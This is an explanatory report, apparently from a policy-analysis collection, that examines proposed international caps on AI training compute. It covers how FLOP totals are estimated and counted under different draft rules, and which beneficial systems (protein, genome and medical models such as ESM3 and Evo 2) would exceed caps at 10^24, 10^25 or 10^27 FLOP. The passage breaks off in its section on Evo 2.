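# Which beneficial AI systems would exceed proposed caps on training compute

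## The proposed caps and what they are meant to allow

A training compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a stated amount of computation. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several such caps, most of them as part of an international treaty. They want to prevent superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They also expect people to keep much of what is useful in AI. Whether they are right depends partly on how much computation useful systems need, because a new medical or scientific system would be allowed if its training stayed under the cap.

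### Compute, and why anyone would cap it

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, very large sets of numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a question or an X-ray, into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer passes examples through the network, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the arithmetic involved in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers as a computer does it. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to set its weights. FLOP per second, which some authors confusingly write as FLOPS, measures a chip's speed.

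*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts the speed of a top-end consumer graphics card at 330 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the card would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold anyone in this debate has proposed for a ban. Developers reach it in days or weeks by running thousands of specialised chips at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

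A rule against dangerous capabilities would be more direct than a cap on compute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Scher and colleagues work, would prefer one in principle. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why its staff settled for compute. Nobody can know what a system can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues distrust capability tests because such tests miss failures nobody has thought of. Aguirre's argument is about supply. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, and points out that a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that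 etch the relevant chips.

Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, though. A model trained with good data and algorithms can outperform one trained with far more compute but worse data and algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At threefold a year, a developer under a fixed cap could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start. The drafters therefore treat their numbers as provisional and mostly expect to lower them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.

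### Tool AI

The systems that the caps are meant to allow are usually called "tool AI". Aguirre defines tool AI through three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Tool AI does not combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, and he wants to prevent systems that do. His safest examples each have one of the properties: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable at one task. Systems with two of the three are more useful and need more care.

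A compute cap measures none of these properties. Among general models, more compute has tended to bring more capability, so the cap is a fair proxy for them. But a model for a single field can take a lot of compute to train if the field has enough data, and an autonomous agent can run on a fairly small model. In principle, a cap could block the specialized model and allow the agent. Aguirre partly agrees. He calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool, unlikely to stop a dangerous human-level system unless it is quite low. He would deal with such systems mainly by making their developers strictly liable for harm, and would use the cap as a backstop against superintelligence.

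### The bans and their numbers

Scher and colleagues state their cap explicitly, as does Aguirre. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed two. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the ban at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he wrote with colleagues, sets it at 10^27 in its 2025 edition, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. The comparison also lists a ban at 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues.

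| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter control from | What should remain, in the authors' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | "current, safe AI applications" |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 (regulation) | "safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems" |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | whatever falls short of "dangerously powerful AI systems" |
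| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 (licence) | "human advancement and technological progress" |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 (reporting) | "(almost) everything humanity wants" |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Their section on thresholds mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and describes it as an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when crossed, not a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so his later reading of the number deserves weight. The rest of the proposal covers mechanisms and gives some idea of what ordinary users would experience. One option is to sell chips with a limited FLOP budget, which the owner must ask an authority to renew when it runs out. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that renewals could be automatic in normal conditions and refused only in high-risk cases.

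Scher and colleagues describe most explicitly what would happen below the ban. The procedure is in Article IV of a version of their treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must notify a new international agency in advance, provide all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. It can also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause. A separate ban applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The agency could grant exemptions, and people could keep using existing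 models.

So a weather service or a hospital group working in the middle band would be legal but would have to wait for an inspector. MIRI acknowledges that its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. It is a little under the compute used for near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), and MIRI says it does not consider even the frontier models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low threshold as a precaution, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to make a superintelligence, the treaty would take a year or two to arrive, and algorithms would improve in the meantime. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods known when the treaty starts, will not be enough. It also grants that a threshold set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial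 capabilities first among the drawbacks of their agreement.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than any existing system had used when he published in March 2025, so imposing it then would not have ruled out any of them. The cap is a little tighter than it looks, because he counts all the computation that goes into a model's output, including running the model. He adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. He has also worked through an example with a ban at 10^26 FLOP, so he does not treat his figure as fixed either.

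Aguirre gives two main arguments that we would "lose surprisingly little". The first is that some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little compute. By his figure, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023. The second is a remark by the economist Michael Webb that models of GPT-4's size could power two or three decades of remarkable economic growth, even if models grew no larger. Both are reasonable arguments for a cap at 10^27 FLOP, but the second does not apply to a cap at 10^24, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times that limit. Aguirre also notes two exceptions. Self-driving looks like a narrow task but seems to need broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, and cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive,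 which he considers a real drawback.

Miotti's proposals have changed over time. The 2023 treaty would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, including existing models, and promises to share the benefits of safe systems around the world. *A Narrow Path* raises the ban to 10^27 FLOP and would require a licence from 10^25. It proposes blocking superintelligence for twenty years and then building "transformative AI under human control", in the hope of ending disease and extreme poverty. A third text, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is a brief for American lawmakers. It keeps the licence at 10^25, praises specialised AI for its economic and military value, and has no numerical ban. Instead, it would prohibit certain capabilities at any scale, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems.

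Because of that last prohibition, staying under the cap may not be enough. *A Narrow Path* contains a similar rule, which readers of an online forum complained was too onerous. The response from *A Narrow Path* was that the rule covers only systems that a computer found by mathematical optimisation. One reader replied that this describes nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. The rule would leave such systems legal, but it could bar people from using them to build better ones.

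### Thresholds that only trigger duties

The same thresholds also appear in rules that don't ban training above them. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature also used 10^26 FLOP in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed in 2025.

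A developer who crosses one of these thresholds must file reports and run tests, but can still train the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis, recommends using thresholds this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Other proposals use the EU's figure of 10^25 to restrict training itself. *A Narrow Path* and the ControlAI brief would require a licence at that level, which the regulator could refuse, and Koopmanschap and Barten read Al Ramiah and colleagues as stopping training there. The EU's experience with 10^25 is therefore not evidence of the losses a ban at the same figure would cause.

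### A ban by capability

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, gives no FLOP number and defines superintelligence by capability. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any such systems that exist. Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

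A model that only predicts protein shapes or rainfall clearly falls outside both definitions. General-purpose assistants are less clearly excluded, because a prosecutor could argue that the best of them already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The wording about easy modification makes that argument easier.

The summary also pauses all "advanced AI development" until the agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. This may matter more than the ban to makers of useful tools, because the summary doesn't define "advanced". Depending on how the term is read, the pause could stop a large weather model along with the chatbots, or affect only a few companies. One practical advantage of a FLOP threshold is that it would remove this ambiguity. But the pause avoids the problem MIRI raises with capability rules, because it takes effect before training and doesn't depend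 on finding out what a finished system can do.

### What a run at each cap costs

MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, and calculates that it would take 730 days on 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used for comparison. Cost and chip time rise in proportion to FLOP, so both can be calculated for runs of other sizes from these figures.

| Training run | Approximate cost | One H100 | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
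|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 32 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 320 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | 32,000 years | 32 years | 4 months |

These figures are favourable. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, running at half its peak speed in a fast low-precision format. Training at higher precision, with the usual interruptions, could easily take two or three times as long. The prices also leave out salaries, data and failed attempts before a successful run. The strictest and loosest bans still differ by a factor of a thousand, which in money is the difference between a large research grant and a project that only the richest companies and governments could pay for.

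Low caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect computing sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and look from outside like any other air-conditioned building. By MIRI's arithmetic, that container could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, while a run at 10^27 would take over three centuries. A low cap would therefore subject many small operators to inspection, including university groups and start-ups, whereas a cap at 10^27 would affect a few very large, easily visible data centres.

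The proposed caps differ enough that some would ban a system that others would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to train the model again, and Miotti's 2023 treaty would forbid even keeping a copy. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would not affect it, and Aguirre's rules would not require its makers to report the training run. The same may be true of a protein model or a driving system, in which case whether it would be allowed depends on which cap is adopted.

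## Working out how much compute a system used

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so anyone applying a cap must first work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares two standard methods. One counts the arithmetic operations that the training required, and the other multiplies the time the chips ran by their speed. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case because its developers published the inputs for both methods.

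### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. To make a prediction, the computer runs a forward pass through the network. Each parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about 4 FLOP more. That gives the usual formula:

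training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the developers trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. An idle expert does no arithmetic, so the active figure is the one to use:

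6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate of 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model over a cap of 10^25.

The token count must include every pass through the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute towards the AI Act's thresholds, give the example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer had only 61 billion tokens of text and trained on them 164 times, which makes 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who counted the text once would get less than 10^21 FLOP and conclude that the model falls below MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22. This mistake is easiest to make in fields where data is scarce and developers reuse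 it heavily.

### Timing the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation at 30–50% in large training runs.

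DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and reports 2.788 million chip-hours in total. That is almost exactly 10^10 chip-seconds. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give a working speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 38.9% of a peak of about 989 trillion:

10^10 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.389 ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP

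The second answer is 18% higher than the first, partly because its chip-hours include 119,000 spent teaching the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 spent on post-training, which the first calculation left out. Without those hours, the second answer drops to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the remaining difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. These comparisons take arithmetic but have no parameters of their own, so the formula leaves them out. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula.

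This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers calculate utilisation by counting operations. An outsider who had only the chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 3 and 5 × 10^24 operations, which is still good enough. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10^24 for the same model. All these figures are over a cap of 10^24 and well under a cap of 10^25.

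### Where the first formula goes wrong

The factor of 6 is right only if the network uses each parameter once per token. Some networks, including some protein-structure models, pass the same input through their layers several times, refining the answer on each pass. Suppose a network makes four passes and the developer runs the backward step only through the last one. Training then takes 4 × 2 + 4 = 12 FLOP per parameter, double what the formula gives. If the backward step goes through all four passes, training takes 24. Epoch AI therefore limits the usual ratio of forward to backward work to non-recurrent dense networks, which use every parameter exactly once.

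The rule often fails for image networks too. Many of them apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a network with few parameters can need a lot of arithmetic. The remedy is to count the connections in each layer.

The formula can also overestimate compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the original 2017 Transformer, the design on which nearly all language models build. It had 213 million parameters, but about 60 million of them were in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up a table entry requires no arithmetic. A layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the formula's estimate is more than a third higher. In large models, these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters, so the error mostly disappears.

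An analyst who can't tell how often a network reuses its weights is better off timing the chips.

### When the developer discloses little

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much the analyst had to assume, and gives each grade a 90% confidence range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. Taken literally, its range is 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Every proposed cap would allow a system at the low end, but only the caps at 10^27 would allow one at the high end.

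A rough estimate is enough for systems far from any proposed cap. The developers of MedBERT, a small model for medical records, trained it for a week on a single Nvidia V100 chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Under any assumption, the training used less than 10^20 FLOP.

If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate compute from test results. For each of many tests, its analysts fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. This is reasonable for tracking an industry but would be a poor way to enforce a cap, because a developer with unusually good data would appear to have exceeded the cap even if it hadn't, and the method could miss a real violation by a developer with poor methods.

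A regulator can demand the training logs. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute to within 30% and to document their assumptions. So the most uncertain estimates are mainly a problem for outsiders who want to know in advance which systems would exceed a cap.

### What to include in the total

The calculations so far cover a single training run from start to finish. Real projects are messier, and deciding what to count can affect the result far more than the choice of method.

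Number format is the simplest example. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and chips work faster with fewer bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its format. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations still count in full. They give no conversion rate, but if one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and be illegal.

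Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 0.2% of the chip-hours. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the first large training run, but they note that Swift, a small robotics model, is an exception because its fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its initial training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well, can also take a lot of compute, much of it to produce the attempts. So can self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against itself.

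Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best 10. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes about 6, so the writing uses 200 units of compute and the training uses 60. The total would be 60 under a rule that counts only updates to the parameters. It would be 260 under the method the European Commission uses to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, because that method also counts the compute used to write all 100 answers, including the 90 the developer discarded.

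Developers also run many experiments before the final run, testing different hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment or the number of layers) and keeping whatever works. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours excludes all of this earlier research. The Commission also excludes experiments if their only contribution was what people learned from them.

The total depends most on how the other models used to build a system are counted. Few developers of medical or scientific tools start from scratch. Many train an existing base model further, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model (distillation). Distillation can make the small model much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The Commission counts the compute used to train the base model but not the compute used to train the teacher. It does count the compute the teacher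 uses to generate the training data, unless that data is publicly available.

Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing this in its recommendations. They would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. That wording fits a company that distils its own large model, but it's less clear how it applies to a hospital that distils someone else's.

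### Two written rules

Two of the proposals for a ban include counting rules detailed enough to apply. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large hyperparameter searches. A developer who tried twenty versions of a model at 10^23 FLOP each could therefore exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit, even though each version used only a tenth of it.

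Under the draft treaty, any further training of a model older than the treaty falls under the lower post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, however much compute the original run used. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. They argue that governments can't stop people from using those models but can stop people from changing them much. The draft doesn't specify whether compute from successive rounds of training is added together. If a developer tried to train an old model ten times at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, it would be up to the inspectors, who must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, to refuse.

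Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, counts every digital computation whose result could have changed the system's output. If a model learned from text that another model wrote, that other model's training counts too, and so does the training of any model it learned from. The counting stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. When it is unclear whether a computation qualifies, it counts. Trial models that people reject don't count, though the rule implies they would if a program made the choice.

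| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit equivalent or actual count, whichever is higher | no rule | all operations equal |
| Rejected trial runs | counted in large searches | not counted if people reject them | not counted if only people learn from them |
| AI-written training data | not mentioned | counted | counted unless public |
| Base model | not added if older than the treaty | added | added |
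| Teacher model | not added | added | not added |

Aguirre's rule follows capability better in one respect, because it counts the teacher model's compute, and a cap that ignores this is easy to evade. But the rule seems impossible to audit in full. Web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, much of it unlabelled, and a strict reading would add the compute of the systems that wrote it to the total for any model trained on it. The European Commission exempts public AI-written data because a developer may be unable to tell it from the rest. The cut-off is also vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a radiologist who corrects two words in a model-drafted report has significantly changed it.

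The rule can also prohibit harmless systems. Three general models, trained separately with 4 × 10^26 FLOP each, would each be legal under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. A tiny model trained on the answers of all three to sort X-rays would be illegal, because its total would include their compute and come to at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

### One medical model under both rules

A hospital group might want a model to summarise patient records. It could start from a general model with 200 billion parameters, which another company trained on 17 trillion tokens and released before any treaty. By the first formula, training the general model took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to outside estimates for GPT-4.

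The group considers three plans. It could fine-tune the general model on 3 billion tokens of the group's own records. It could train the model further on 150 billion tokens of medical text, hoping to improve its medical knowledge. Or it could have the general model write 100 billion tokens of practice summaries and use them to train a new model of 3 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply on the hospital's own computers.

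| Plan | The group's own training | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on records | 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP | no permission needed | 2.0 × 10^25: must register |
| Train further on medical text | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | banned | 2.1 × 10^25: must register |
| Train a small model on AI-written summaries | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP | no permission needed | 2.0 × 10^25: must register |

The treaty draft is more lenient than Aguirre's rule on the first and third plans but stricter on the second, which it forbids. Aguirre's rule gives nearly the same total for all three plans, because the general model accounts for almost all of the compute. His example of implementing the cap requires only registration above 10^25. But if a government combined his counting rule with a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, all three plans would be illegal.

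In the third plan, writing the practice summaries takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^22 FLOP, over twenty times as much as training the small model on them. Producing text doesn't optimise any parameters, so the most natural reading of the treaty draft leaves it out. If inspectors did count it, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each such run in writing at the site, and the group could use only techniques on an official list. Depending on the rule, the same small model counts as having used about 2 × 10^21, 4 × 10^22 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

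The European Commission has a different test for people who modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be almost 7 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the hospital group needs for any of its plans. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under the treaty draft's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP, the larger the model, the less new data it can be trained on. With a base model of 7 billion parameters, the group could use all 150 billion tokens of medical text and stay below even the monitored threshold.

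### The criticism that FLOP is too easy to manipulate

In July 2024, the main rules that used compute thresholds were President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act, and neither explained in detail how to measure FLOP. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that this made the measure easy to manipulate, and possibly irrelevant. Models pass from one developer to another, and each may add training without knowing how much the model has already had. Many products combine several models, none of which would cross a threshold alone. Where different fields have different thresholds, developers can change the mix of their data to qualify for a higher one. Hooker also asked whether regulators should count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones.

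Heim and Koessler, who are more favourable to thresholds, also wrote that no standard method existed. Since then, the Commission's guidelines and the two rules above have answered much of this criticism. When a developer trains experts together, the count includes only the experts active for each token, because the chips perform operations only for those. When a developer trains models separately and then merges them, the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. It also gives default figures to anyone who modifies a model without knowing its history. But the rules contradict each other on base models and teachers, so there is still no common standard, and Hooker's call for consistent guidance across jurisdictions has not been met.

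Products made of several models remain a problem. Aguirre's rule covers them in principle, because it counts everything that contributes to an output. The draft treaty counts each training run separately, so a company could, subject to approval, train a dozen specialised models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and then combine them.

Hooker's most serious point concerns improvements that need little or no training. A model can perform much better if it reasons at length, tries several answers, searches a database or reads a whole book before replying. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques give gains of 5 to 20 times. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting and similar methods from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Aguirre's speed limit partly addresses this objection, though it is high enough to leave ordinary products alone. These improvements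 are a gap in a training cap for someone who wants to prevent superintelligence, but they also mean that doctors and scientists could keep getting better results from models that are already legal.

Hooker proposed replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures of risk. That could work for reporting duties, where the aim is to examine the largest models of the day. It would make little sense for a ban, because the limit would rise if every developer trained larger models, whereas those who proposed the caps expect to lower them as algorithms improve.

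## Protein, genome and drug-design models

AlphaFold, Aguirre's main example of a useful system that needs little compute, falls well below every proposed cap, as do most other biology models. The exceptions are ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train them again. A cap of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of the models below.

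### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by binding to a protein. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It relies on a clue from evolution that Latent Space's *ESM* explains: if two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across many species, they are probably close together in space. Two of its developers won a Nobel Prize for it, and its public database holds 214 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, an open model from MIT and the company Recursion, makes similar predictions and estimates how tightly a drug molecule will bind to a protein.

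Protein language models are trained more like chatbots. The developer hides some amino acids in a sequence and trains the model to guess them, which requires no laboratory measurements. Meta's ESM-2 is the best known, and other groups mostly use it as a base model for their own tools. xTrimoPGLM, from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, is a much larger model of the same general type. ESM3 can generate new proteins, including a fluorescent one unlike any found in nature.

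Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released two further models, ESMC and ESMFold2, in May 2026. ESMC is a successor to ESM-2, and ESMFold2 uses ESMC to predict structures. Biohub (2026) describes using ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designs and 15–29% of those derived from antibodies bound to their targets. The computer search took days, whereas developing a single preclinical candidate typically takes three to four years.

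### Estimating their compute

AlphaFold 2 passes its input through the network several times, so timing the chips is safer than counting parameters. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips, each with a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

64 × (123 × 10^12) × 950,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a seven-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Aguirre gives a hundred-thousandth, but his argument holds as long as the gap is large. AlphaFold 3 took more compute, about 20 days on 256 Nvidia A100s, or roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP at 30–40% utilisation. This is a twentieth of the lowest cap but above the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Boltz-2 follows AlphaFold 3's design, so its training compute is probably within a factor of ten of AlphaFold 3's.

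The two standard methods of estimating training compute give different results for xTrimoPGLM. Its developers trained the 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The same report says training ran on 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If the chips ran throughout at the usual 30–50% utilisation, the total would be 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the lowest cap. The first estimate is more reliable, because the calendar dates probably include interruptions and idle time.

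ESM3 is even closer to the lowest cap, exceeding it by only 7%. Its developers report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* roughly supports this figure, since it puts Evo 2 at about twice ESM3's compute, which implies about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3. The 7% excess is smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in a developer's estimate. If the cap had existed, the developers could have stayed under it by stopping training slightly early, with almost no loss.

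Biohub's model card, *ESMC*, gives 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for the version of ESMC with 6 billion parameters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^23, based on the 6.2 trillion tokens used to train each of the three versions. (A Biohub web page gives 1.26 × 10^22 for every version, which can only be right for the smallest.) Even the smallest version, which has 300 million parameters and fits on a laptop, is over the monitored threshold, so Biohub would have needed an international agency's approval to train it.

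Whether ESMFold2 would exceed a cap depends on how the rules treat base models. Its own network has only about 200 million parameters, and Biohub gives no FLOP figure for training it. Its main input comes from ESMC, so Aguirre and the European Commission would add ESMC's training compute. Aguirre's rule would also add AlphaFold 2's compute, because ESMFold2's training data includes structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted, but this adds only about 1% to the total.

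| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training FLOP | Basis for the figure | 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | mainly measured protein structures | 3 × 10^21 | chip time | below |
| AlphaFold 3 | under 1 billion | mainly measured structures | about 5 × 10^22 | chip time | below |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | about 50 million protein sequences | over 10^22 | Epoch AI | below |
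| Evo 2, small version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion DNA bases | 1.0 × 10^23 | formula | below |
| ESMC | 6 billion | 2.8 billion protein sequences | 2.4 × 10^23 | Biohub | below |
| ESMFold2 | 6.2 billion with ESMC | measured and predicted structures | at least 2.4 × 10^23 with ESMC | Biohub's figure for ESMC | probably below |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens of protein | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI | below |
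| ESM3 | 98 billion | 2.8 billion proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | developers | **above** |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion DNA bases | 2.2 × 10^24 | formula | **above** |

All of these models are below 10^25. But if the drafters of the 10^24 cap lowered it to 10^23 to keep up with better algorithms, it would also cover xTrimoPGLM, ESMC and ESMFold2, and the small version of Evo 2 would be right at the limit.

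### Evo 2

Evo 2 is the clearest case of a beneficial, specialised model that a low cap would forbid. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. It learns by predicting the next letter of DNA, in genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and people. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report training a model of 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion letters, each of which is one token:

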